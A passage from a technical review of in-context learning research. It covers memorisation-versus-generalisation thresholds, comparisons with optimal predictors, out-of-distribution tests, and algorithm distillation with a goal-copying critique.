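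The threshold may arise because a network generalises when it has no room to store more tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this with a one-layer transformer on a similar matching problem. They trained it on K items, each a random list of numbers with one of two labels. When K was below about 10,000, the network memorised the labels. Above that, it learned to find the matching item in its context and copy its label.

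The network had room to memorise far more than 10,000 items, so whether it memorised them or learned to copy depended on speed rather than capacity. The time needed to memorise the items grew roughly as K^0.7, while the time needed to learn to copy did not depend on K. The two parts of the network learn side by side, and whichever performs well first removes most of the error that the other would have learned from. The network therefore memorises when there are few items and copies when there are many, although in the second case memorisation continues very slowly and can eventually take over.

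Nguyen and Reddy used this theory to predict that the threshold would follow a power law in the number of examples in the context, with an exponent of about 1.43. They measured 1.41. They also trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, close to the threshold, changing only the random starting weights. Some quickly learned to copy and others never did, with few in between. A conclusion based on a single training run near the threshold could therefore be due to chance.

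Nguyen and Reddy's account of transient generalisation seems to conflict with that of Singh and colleagues. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, copying faded when they put a stronger penalty on the weights that did the copying, whereas Singh and colleagues found that a penalty preserved it. The results probably differ because the penalties affected different weights. When Singh and colleagues penalised only the attention layers, which compare items in the context, copying still faded, but it lasted longer when they penalised only the layers that probably store the labels.

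### Mapping task count against training time

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of tasks and the length of training together. They used three problems: linear regression, classifying items with labelled examples in the context, and predicting the colour of the next ball from an urn. For each, they calculated a memorising predictor M, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor G, which knows the distribution that those tasks came from. They then placed the transformer h between the two:

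relative distance = ½ [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

Here d measures how different two sets of predictions are. The relative distance is 0 if the transformer matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. After one example in the slope problem, ridge regression estimates 0.40 and the memorising predictor estimates 0.96. A model that answers 0.45 has a relative distance of about 0.09, so it is much closer to ridge regression. Relative distance can't show whether a model is close to either predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues also reported the absolute distances.

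The maps looked similar for all three problems. With few tasks, the transformer soon behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many it behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, it generalised first and memorised later. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a related contrast in a simplified model, where test loss rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

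Wurgaft and colleagues explain these maps as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the transformer's predictions as a mixture of the two reference predictors, in which the memorising one has weight 1/(1 + e^−η), with

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is, which they estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They fitted α, γ and β, an exponent inside ΔC. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more. With more tasks, the memorising predictor has more to store and gains less from storing it, so the switch to memorising comes later. They predicted that this delay would grow faster than the number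 of tasks, and found this in their experiments.

For linear regression, the fitted formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. This is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested it only on sequences from training tasks. Predicting the transformers' answers on new tasks would be a harder test.

They also dispute what the threshold means. Raventós and colleagues found that, above it, further training only moved their transformers closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with large pools moved closer to both reference predictors during training, but approached the memorising one faster. They expect such models to switch to memorising eventually, though possibly only after extremely long training. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a poorly trained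 model starts out far from both predictors and can approach both at once. It is still uncertain what would happen in much longer runs than either group tried.

A more recent study suggests there may be two thresholds. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A model can recognise which training chain it is seeing, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With either strategy, it can use how often each state occurs or which states follow which. Gibson and colleagues compared the transformers with four reference predictors, one for each combination.

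When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers memorised them. With slightly more, they first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, then switched to memorising. The delay before this switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues estimate it would become infinite at about 7,000. They argue that the lower threshold depends on learning speed and the upper one on how many chains the network can represent.

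The evidence for the lower threshold is stronger because it comes from experiments that changed the speeds directly. Slowing the part of the network that estimates probabilities roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold is extrapolated from runs that ended before it could be observed. If it is real, capacity does matter, but only for whether generalisation lasts.

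### Is generalising just unfinished memorising?

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports the same sequence of generalising and then memorising in a much simpler learner, a kernel machine. A kernel machine predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each of its training inputs and combining their answers accordingly. The similarity measure is fixed in advance, so it cannot develop new features as a neural network can. Here, each input was a whole regression problem, with several examples and a query.

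Turnbull and Simon derived what the kernel machine learns as its training data grow. It first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term that multiplies each example's target by its input, adds up the results and applies the total to the query. With this term, it can solve new tasks fairly well. It learns the more complicated terms that pull its estimate towards particular training tasks only later, and its error on new tasks then rises again.

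The slope example shows why a partly learned memoriser can resemble ridge regression. Let s be the sum of x times y over the examples. The memoriser's estimate is tanh(s/σ²), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. The ridge estimate is s/(Σx² + σ²), which is a straight line in s if the inputs are about the same size each time. A learner that has so far fitted only a straight line to the memoriser's curve will therefore give answers close to ridge regression's. Once it learns the bends in the curve, its estimates will start to shift towards −1 and +1.

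The early terms depend mainly on the average and spread of the training tasks, and the later ones on finer details of their distribution. Slopes of +1 and −1 have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as does the standard normal distribution, so a learner that responds only to those two quantities can't distinguish the two distributions. In a similar experiment with three coefficients, Turnbull and Simon chose just four training tasks with the right average and spread. A simple network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not begun to memorise after a billion training sequences.

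They then tested whether this applies to transformers, which do learn features. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 regression tasks. The pools had the same average and spread but different kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution. With an ordinary random pool, the transformer generalised and then memorised. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of the original delayed memorisation, and with no excess kurtosis the transformer kept generalising until the end of training. Every pool had the same number of tasks, so the number of tasks can't be the only thing that decides whether a model memorises.

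Turnbull and Simon conclude that learning to generalise in this setting is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". One could read this as weakening the claim that such a model has learned how to learn. Nothing in its training favoured a general procedure over memorizing the tasks, and with enough training it would have memorized them. Even a machine with fixed features can generalise in this setting, so we may not need to suppose that the transformer discovered anything sophisticated.

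However, a model's training history doesn't change what it does with a new task. A model that fits unseen lines more accurately as it gets more examples meets Kirsch and colleagues' definition of a learning algorithm, whether that ability came from design or from stopping training early. The kernel machine also meets the definition. On this definition, the result explains how a learning procedure can arise when the training objective favours memorisation. It would undermine the claim only if learning to learn also required that training had aimed at a general procedure, or that the procedure would survive further training. Those are reasonable things to want from a model, but they don't determine whether it can learn a new task now.

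The result does give a reason for caution about what the procedure is. Turnbull and Simon calculate that, on average, the simple term recovers only a fraction L/(L + D + 1) of the true coefficients, where L is the number of examples and D is the number of coefficients. With 16 examples and 8 coefficients, that is 64%. The transformers that matched ridge regression in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues must have learned something more accurate. The ability to form features may help. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner with one that can form its own features, and finds that more varied training tasks improved both on new tasks. The added variety also made the kernel learner less accurate on its training tasks, while its main effect on the feature learner was better generalisation.

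Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They expect something similar to hold for other kinds of in-context learning but do not try to show it.

### Comparing agents with optimal ones

The same approach works for agents. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four bandit problems with two slot machines each. They chose problems for which they could calculate a Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of its evidence given the true distribution of tasks. For the bandits, they calculated it using Gittins indices.

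On the prediction problems, they gave the trained network and the optimal agent the same observations and compared their predictions. On the bandits, they compared total rewards instead, because two optimal agents can pull different machines when several choices are equally good. On all 14 problems, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. In the examples they show, this remained true over 30 steps, although training had used only 20.

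Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks kept track of the same information as an optimal agent. In a bandit task where each machine either pays out or doesn't, an optimal agent only needs to remember the wins and losses on each machine. They trained one small network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into the optimal agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs.

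Translating the trained network's internal states into the optimal agent's worked well. Translating the other way was less reliable, probably because the trained network also stores irrelevant details. For example, a trained network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although an optimal predictor of coin flips treats them as the same evidence. A good translation is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit problems, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large recurrent network retains some information about all its past inputs.

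This is good evidence that the agents learned a nearly optimal procedure for the tasks they trained on. The test differs from the one Raventós and colleagues ran because Mikulik and colleagues drew new tasks from the full distribution throughout training, so there was no short list to memorise and no separate memoriser to rule out. An equivalent test for bandits would train an agent on a fixed set of machines, perhaps with payout rates of only 20% or 80%, and then give it one that pays out half the time. An agent that had learned only the training machines would assign high probability to 20% or 80%, or keep switching between the two, while one with a general procedure would settle near 50%.

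### What the comparison cannot settle

Reference predictors are available only for simple problems. To calculate a memoriser's predictions, researchers need a complete list of the training tasks and the probability of every observation under each one. No one has such a list for a language model, and Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks. The thresholds don't apply to language models either, because they change with the problem, the network and the length of training.

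What a close match shows also depends on whether researchers considered the right alternatives. If they compare a model with only two predictors, they may describe it as closer to one of them when it is doing something else. The Markov chain experiments, for example, needed four predictors.

Even a perfect match in outputs doesn't show how a model produces them. Gibson and colleagues found that two different mechanisms in a transformer can both give optimal predictions for new chains, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

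Two procedures can also agree on every test researchers run and disagree on others. Suppose a model learns to estimate a slope from ten examples by adding up x times y and always dividing by 10.25. When every x is 1, this matches ridge regression exactly. If every x is 2 and the true slope is 0.5, ridge regression gives 0.50, but the shortcut gives 1.95. Only a test with inputs unlike those in training would reveal the difference.

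## Testing on tasks, functions and datasets unlike the training ones

Testing a model on problems unlike those it was trained on doesn't require a complete list of the training tasks, so this control also works for image datasets and language models. However, its results are easy to overstate because test tasks vary in how much they differ from the training tasks.

### Degrees of novelty

Suppose researchers train a model on straight lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1. Each prompt contains a few points from one line, with x between −1 and 1, and the model must predict y at another x. The researchers could then test it on several kinds of new material.

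| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Data from a known task | New points from one of the training lines |
| Parameters in a known family | A line with slope 0.4 that was not in training, or one with slope 5 |
| Input distribution | One of the training lines, but with x between 5 and 10 |
| Function family | A sine wave |
| Dataset | For an image classifier, pictures of clothing after training on handwritten digits |

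The line with slope 0.4 is an unseen task, but the training-task distribution could have produced it. The slope of 5, the larger inputs, the sine wave and the clothing are each out-of-distribution in a different way. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the inputs, in the function, and in the query alone. In a query-only change, for instance, every example has x below 1 and the model has to predict y at x = 5.

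### Many unseen tasks from a few parts

The number of unseen tasks a model can do is a poor measure of how far it generalises, because many tasks can share the same few parts. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with parity tasks in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each choice of secret positions is a separate task, so a 15-digit string with seven secret positions allows 6,435 tasks. After training on about 122 of them, a transformer scored more than 95% on the others.

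It managed this by writing out intermediate answers, a technique called chain of thought. It gave the parity of the first secret position, then of the first two, and so on. Each step adds one position, with only 15 to choose from. In general, T steps with D options each can make D^T tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that training on D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks, with plenty of data from each, can be enough to cover all D^T. Without the intermediate answers, their transformers did little better than guessing on unseen tasks, however many tasks they trained on.

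Abedsoltan and colleagues ran two further tests with ten digits and three secret positions, listed in order. When they left every task that used both position 4 and position 6 out of training, the transformer still scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they left out every task with position 5 in second place, it scored 45.6%, no better than guessing. The training tasks covered every step needed for the first set of omitted tasks, but not for the second.

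This is close to task identification, applied to the parts of a task. The transformer uses the examples to identify which known step comes next, and a simple classifier could usually read the chosen position from its internal state. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to long tasks that are missing from a language model's training but split into subtasks that are not. Combining known parts in new ways is a valuable ability, but a much narrower one than a figure of 6,000 unseen tasks suggests.

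### From digits to clothing

Kirsch and colleagues tested a larger step, from one image dataset to another. They started with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and made many tasks out of it. For task k, they treated each image x as a list of numbers, multiplied it by a random matrix A_k, and shuffled the ten class numbers with a random permutation ρ_k:

(x, y) → (A_k x, ρ_k(y)).

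The matrix mixes all the pixels together, so a scrambled 7 no longer looks like a 7, though two similar 7s remain similar to each other. A model that has not memorised a particular scrambling can't recognise the digits, but it can learn from labelled examples which scrambled images belong together.

The transformer saw 100 images in a row and classified each one before seeing its label. Kirsch and colleagues measured how much its accuracy improved from the first image to the last on training tasks, on new scramblings of the digits, and on scramblings of Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

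With few training tasks, the transformer memorised, and it barely improved on the training tasks, new scramblings or clothing. With more, it moved to task identification and improved on the training tasks only. It needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks to improve on new scramblings and clothing as well. At around 6,000 tasks, some training runs ended up memorising and others generalising, with hardly any in between.

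As a control, a separate network saw one image at a time, with no labelled examples from the same task. Larger versions could fit more training tasks, roughly in proportion to their size, but none did well on new scramblings. The transformer's success on new scramblings must therefore have come from the examples.

Kirsch and colleagues also compared the transformer with other learning methods on more datasets. The table shows each method's accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 labelled ones. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Every method was trained beforehand on scrambled MNIST only, except plain gradient descent (SGD), which started from scratch on each task. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%.

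| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| SGD | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |

The transformer beat gradient descent by 11 points on clothing and 15 on Japanese characters, though it had trained on neither. It also did as well on clothing as a transformer trained on clothing. This is good evidence of a learning procedure that works across these datasets. VSML, an earlier method with helpful symmetries built into the network by hand, did even better.

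The scores on CIFAR10 and SVHN are low, but gradient descent scored even lower, so 99 scrambled images are probably too few to learn much from. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network trained on ImageNet. Most of that gain came from what that network had already learned about photographs, as in the frozen-feature experiments by Tian and colleagues.

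The two lowest rows for MNIST need different explanations. The LSTM, a recurrent network, scored only 25% on the kind of task it was trained on, so its low scores elsewhere don't show a failure to transfer. Kirsch and colleagues attribute its low scores to its small memory. They suggest that MAML scored low because it relies on reusing features, which helps little when every task scrambles the pixels differently.

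There are two reasons to read the transformer's advantage cautiously. First, gradient descent made one update per image, in order, whereas the transformer could look back at all 99. Several passes over the same images would have made a stronger baseline. Second, the test images were scrambled too, which removes much of what makes clothing look different from digits. The transformer had learned to cope with differences in pixel arrangement and class numbering, because those were what varied in training.

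### Known functions outside their training range

Regression allows more precise tests, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Garg and colleagues, whose transformers matched least squares on new linear functions, first ruled out a simple form of memorisation. They trained their model on functions built from 32 million lists of coefficients. Reusing the best of these lists for each new function would give an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 40 examples, the model's error was below 0.001.

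Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts. In one test, each of the 20 input numbers kept the same sign in every example, while the query had a different pattern of signs. A method that looked for similar examples would do badly here, but the model's error was only 0.004. When they added noise to the answers, which was absent from training, the model's errors stayed close to those of least squares. Tripling the coefficients raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, although least squares would still have been exact. They concluded that the model had learned linear regression "to some generality", which seems fair if the inputs stay about the same size as in training.

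*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) defines two standards for in-context learning. A model has in-distribution in-context learning if it predicts accurately when the functions and inputs come from the training distributions. It has distribution-independent in-context learning if it predicts accurately for every function in the family and any inputs, as long as the examples are enough to determine the function. Least squares meets the second standard for noiseless lines, since any two distinct points determine a line.

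Naim and colleagues trained transformers on polynomials, drawing the inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients but not of the inputs. The table shows the results for straight lines. The relative error is the mean squared error divided by the mean squared target, so always answering zero would score 1.

| Range of coefficients in the test | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
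|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's relative error | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Polynomials of degree two to six gave similar results. In another test, the researchers multiplied every answer in a prompt by the same factor. Least squares multiplies its prediction by that factor too, but the transformers' predictions grew too slowly. Relative error also rose for a nonlinear function of ten inputs that was not a polynomial, from 0.23 to 0.77 when the inputs covered three times their training range.

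Distribution-independence is a very strict standard. Naim and colleagues prove that a transformer which normalises its final layer, as standard ones do, can only give answers within a fixed range, so it must fail once the right answer is large enough. A pocket calculator also fails on numbers too long for its display, and we still accept that it can add. The failure counts against these transformers because it came after only a modest change, a tripling of the range of the coefficients, which would not have affected a model running least squares. The output limit was not the only cause, because transformers trained without the final normalisation failed in much the same way.

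Training on a wider range of values moved the point of failure further out but made the model less accurate on the original range. A transformer trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had a mean squared error of 0.03 on lines with coefficients in that range, compared with 4.29 for the original model. On the original range, its error was 0.01, compared with 0.000009 for the original model.

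This may also help explain why Garg and colleagues' model coped better with tripled coefficients. They used normal distributions, which occasionally produce large values, while a uniform distribution never exceeds its limits. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) reports a related trade-off. Training distributions with more extreme tasks made models better at picking the right task after a shift, but worse at generalising when training data were limited.

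### New families of function

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of two function families. One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only two. The resulting transformer did about as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family from the examples. The transformers trained on only one family did badly on the other, even though both families are linear.

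Another mixture contained both straight lines and sine waves. The transformer could fit either, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, because a line or a wave alone was a good approximation, but became erratic when both parts mattered. Yadlowsky and colleagues found similar limits for sine waves alone. Their transformers predicted well at frequencies that were uncommon in training, but failed at frequencies so extreme that only about 100 of a billion training examples would have included them.

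These transformers may have learned a method for learning the old family of functions even though they fail on a new one, because every learning method suits some functions and not others. Least squares, for example, can't fit a sine wave. A more informative test is whether the model fails in the same way as a known method would.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks and tested each transformer on the other families. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model from the transformer's training family to the same examples by gradient descent. With enough examples, the two had similar errors. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic ones as a fitted linear function. Both also had a spike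 in error at 20 examples, which is typical of linear regression when the number of examples equals the number of coefficients.

This result supports the claim that the transformers had learned a regression method, though a narrow one. The results of Naim and colleagues count against that claim, because their transformers failed in cases where regression succeeds. Wang and colleagues changed the shape of the function but not the distribution of the inputs, whereas Naim and colleagues used the same shape of function with values of different sizes. The two sets of results are compatible, because a transformer can behave like linear regression on values of a familiar size and stop doing so on larger ones.

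Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three families and tested it on four new ones, including cubic functions and square roots. It did about as well as the best of the three specialists, which was always the one trained on neural networks. Neural networks can approximate many other functions, so this specialist could fit the new functions with functions from its own family. Garg and colleagues had also seen a transformer trained on neural networks generalize to linear functions. Its error was 0.01 after 100 examples, compared with 0.003 for a neural network trained on those examples.

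The same limit affects the abstract-label test that Pan and colleagues used on language models. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version in which a linear function of the input determined its class and each prompt gave the classes new labels. A transformer trained on many different labels could use labels it had never seen, but it failed when a quadratic function determined the class, even though the prompt contained the right label. Learning new labels for familiar distinctions is therefore a different ability from learning new distinctions, as Pan and colleagues suspected.

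### What varied in training

In these findings, models tend to generalise over whatever varied widely in their training and to treat whatever stayed the same as fixed. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer coped with new arrangements of pixels because every training task had a different one. Naim and colleagues' transformers were trained on no coefficients above 1, and they went wrong on values not far above it. The variety also has to be of the right kind. Training on more tasks from the same family did not help Wang and colleagues' transformers with new families.

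In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly by training transformers on linear functions with ten coefficients. They scaled each function's coefficient vector to length 1, so each function corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training directions all lay within a certain angle of one chosen direction. Goddard and colleagues varied this angle from 15° to 180°, where 180° includes every direction.

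When the angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the training range and worse outside it. Above that angle, they did about equally well in all directions, including the one opposite the centre of the range. An ideal predictor that treated only the training directions as possible could not have done this, because its estimate would never leave the range. Adding noise to the answers raised the angle at which this change happened to about 135°.

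Most directions in ten dimensions are roughly at right angles to any given one, so training on those within 120° left out only about 6% of all directions. This makes the result less dramatic than it sounds, but the test was still meaningful, since the farthest directions were 60° from any in training. Transformers trained on directions within only 45°, less than 1% of the total, also did better outside that range than the ideal predictor, though far from perfectly.

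Goddard and colleagues then also varied the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the training range. With many tasks, they generalised only within the training range if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. A transformer can therefore pass the task-diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues and still fail outside the training distribution.

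Theoretical work is consistent with this. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* proves that, with diverse enough training, a simplified model can have almost no error on a task that had zero probability in training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a limit on how much performance can drop. This limit grows in proportion to the distance between the training and test distributions, so it is useful mainly for small shifts.

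Some recent evidence comes from generating data rather than predicting numbers or labels. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), a transformer learned to generate new points resembling the ones in its prompt. Its training data included the outline and eyes of a cartoon face but not the mouth. Given points from a smiling mouth, it generated new points along the same curve. However, the mouth lay inside the outline of the face, so the transformer did not have to generate points far outside the region covered by its training data.

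### Choosing baselines

A score on an out-of-distribution task means little without a baseline. Suppose researchers train a model only on straight lines, with positive and negative coefficients equally likely, then test it on points from y = x², with x between −1 and 1. If the model ignored the examples, its best strategy in training would be to always answer 0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.20 on the new task. The best straight line is flat at y = 1/3, with an error of 0.09. Fitting a quadratic gives an error of 0.

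If the model's error is 0.09, it has more than halved its error by using the examples, but it has only done what a line-fitter would do, because the best straight line has the same error. Its error would have to be clearly below 0.09 to show that it had learned a kind of function outside its training family.

A claim of out-of-distribution learning therefore needs at least three baselines. A model given no examples shows how much of the score comes from stored knowledge. The best predictor from the training family shows whether the model has gone beyond that family. A standard learner given the same examples shows how much there was to learn from them. If every method does badly, as on SVHN, a low score is not evidence that the model can't learn.

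The standard learner can also be too weak a comparison, because training may have given the model useful information about the tasks. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) addresses this with two ideal learners. One is given only the new task's examples, while the other is also given the representation that all the tasks share. A model that beats the first must be using knowledge from training, and the gap between it and the second shows how much it still lacks.

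The choice of baseline also affects what we can conclude about language models. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, a task in which a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels. It scored close to 10%, the same as guessing, but did much better when the prompt repeated the same few pairs and it only had to look up the answer. A smaller transformer trained on the task could do it, but it had learned during training what kind of rule to expect, while Llama had to work that out from the prompt. Llama-3-8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, and a random rule over that many inputs is hard for any method to learn from a short prompt. Fitting an ordinary linear classifier to the same examples would help to interpret the result. If it also scored near 10%, the prompt was too short to teach the rule, and Llama's failure would be little evidence about its ability to learn.

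## Algorithm distillation and the goal-copying explanation

How much we can conclude from algorithm distillation also depends on the choice of baseline. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other agents' learning, and concluded that they had turned an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm into one that runs in the transformer's context, with fixed weights. Their agents improved from episode to episode on tasks they had not trained on. In most of the environments, though, an agent could improve just as much by returning to wherever it last found a reward, and most of the published controls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

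### How the method works

Algorithm distillation starts by using a source algorithm to train a separate agent on each of many tasks. The researchers save each agent's whole learning history, from when it is incompetent to when it is good at its task.

The second step is to train one transformer to predict the source agents' actions. It minimises

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₙ,ₜ | hₙ,ₜ₋₁, oₙ,ₜ),

where n numbers the histories and t the steps within a history. The observation at that step is o, the action the source agent took is a, and h is the record of all earlier observations, actions and rewards. P_θ is the probability that the transformer gives to the action. If it gives the right action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Nothing in the loss favours high scores. Rewards matter only as part of the input, where they may help to predict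 what the source agent did next. Full histories are too long for a transformer, so Laskin and colleagues trained it on random stretches that covered several episodes.

In the third step, the transformer chooses its own actions in a new task. Its context starts empty and fills with its observations, actions and rewards, keeping only the most recent ones.

Imitation could produce improvement because the source agents were improving. In a typical stretch of history, the later episodes are a little better than the earlier ones, so an accurate predictor has to choose slightly better actions than those in its context. When the transformer acts for itself, its own slightly better actions enter the context, and it can improve on them in turn. Laskin and colleagues call this a policy improvement operator. (Whether the process can carry a model past its source is a separate question, which the next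 section takes up.)

### The test environments

Laskin and colleagues chose environments where an agent can't tell which task it has from its observations. In the "dark" environments, the agent sees only its own coordinates.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Number of tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | A goal square in a 9-by-9 grid, in 20 steps from the centre | 81 | 1 each time it is on the goal |
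| Dark Room (Hard) | A goal square in a 17-by-17 grid | 289 | 1, once per episode |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key and then a door in a 9-by-9 grid, in 50 steps from a random square | 6,561 | 1 for the key and 1 for the door |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D room, seen through small colour images, in 50 steps | Unlimited | 1 for reaching it |

The source algorithm for the dark environments was A3C, in which many copies of an agent (here 100) play at the same time and share what they learn. For Watermaze, it was a version of DQN, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.

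The fifth environment was a bandit with ten slot machines and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which always picks the machine with the highest optimistic estimate of its payout. Machines it has rarely tried get higher estimates, so UCB keeps exploring until it has enough evidence to stop. The odd-numbered machines were the better ones 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered ones were during testing.

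### What the baselines and ablations showed

The main baseline was expert distillation, which uses the same network and the same multi-episode context but trains only on expert episodes. Its score stayed flat or fell during the test in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. In Key-to-Door it rose slightly, because the random starting squares sometimes put the agent close to the key. Algorithm distillation improved in every environment, so a long context can't fully explain its improvement.

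Laskin and colleagues also tested both models in Dark Room after filling their contexts with episodes from different stages of a source agent's training. The expert-distilled model stayed at roughly the source agent's level in those episodes. The algorithm-distilled model improved until it was close to optimal, and it reached that level sooner when the episodes in its context were better.

The distilled model needed much less experience than the source algorithm to reach a good score, though the source ended up slightly higher. Much of this speedup came from imitating single copies of an agent that had learned alongside many others. To check that parallel copies weren't the only reason, Laskin and colleagues trained a single-copy A3C agent on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes and kept only every tenth episode. The transformer trained on these 200-episode histories still learned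 much faster than the source. Dropping episodes accounts for part of that speedup, because an agent appears to improve about ten times as fast when nine-tenths of its episodes are removed.

Laskin and colleagues trained RL² directly on reward for a billion steps and used it as a rough upper bound on performance. Algorithm distillation matched its final score in the dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. An imitator can therefore do about as well as an agent trained for reward, but similar scores don't show that the two use the same procedure.

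The transformer first showed signs of improvement when its context was about as long as one episode, and it needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal.

The number of training tasks also mattered. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on test tasks. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat, and the best were those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks. Even their training left out most tasks, so the best models can't have been choosing from a stored list of whole tasks. However, their training had probably included all the parts. In 1,212 randomly chosen tasks, each square holds the key about 15 times and the door about 15 times, so an unseen task is a new pairing of familiar squares. This resembles the parity tasks in the previous section, where many unseen tasks shared a few familiar steps.

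### The goal-copying explanation

Within each of the four navigation environments, tasks differ only in where things are, so the rule from the first section (return to the last reward, and otherwise wander) could be enough to solve them, as a critic of the paper argued in 2022. Laskin and colleagues describe the behaviour in Dark Room (Hard) similarly, as inferring the goal from earlier episodes in the context. They take this as evidence that the model learned to explore and to exploit what it found, while the critic took it as evidence of a shortcut.

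Dark Room is simple enough that the rule's average score can be calculated. From the centre of a 9-by-9 grid, the goal is on average 20/9 steps away horizontally and 20/9 vertically, or 4.44 steps in total. If the goal is d steps away, an agent that remembers where it is arrives on step d and can stay there until step 20. The agent collects 21 − d rewards, counting every step that ends on the goal, as *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) does for this environment. (If the goal is the centre square, the agent stays put and collects 20.) The average over all 81 positions is about 16.5 out of 20. No agent can do better, even if it is told where the goal is, so a high final score can't distinguish goal-copying from anything more sophisticated.

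The rise in the score can't distinguish them either. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 20, and an agent can sweep one block in a single episode. Suppose a hand-written program searches a new block in each episode until it finds the goal, stays there, and goes straight back in every later episode. Its average score, excluding the case where the goal is in the centre, would be as follows.

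| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (out of 20) | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 16.5 |

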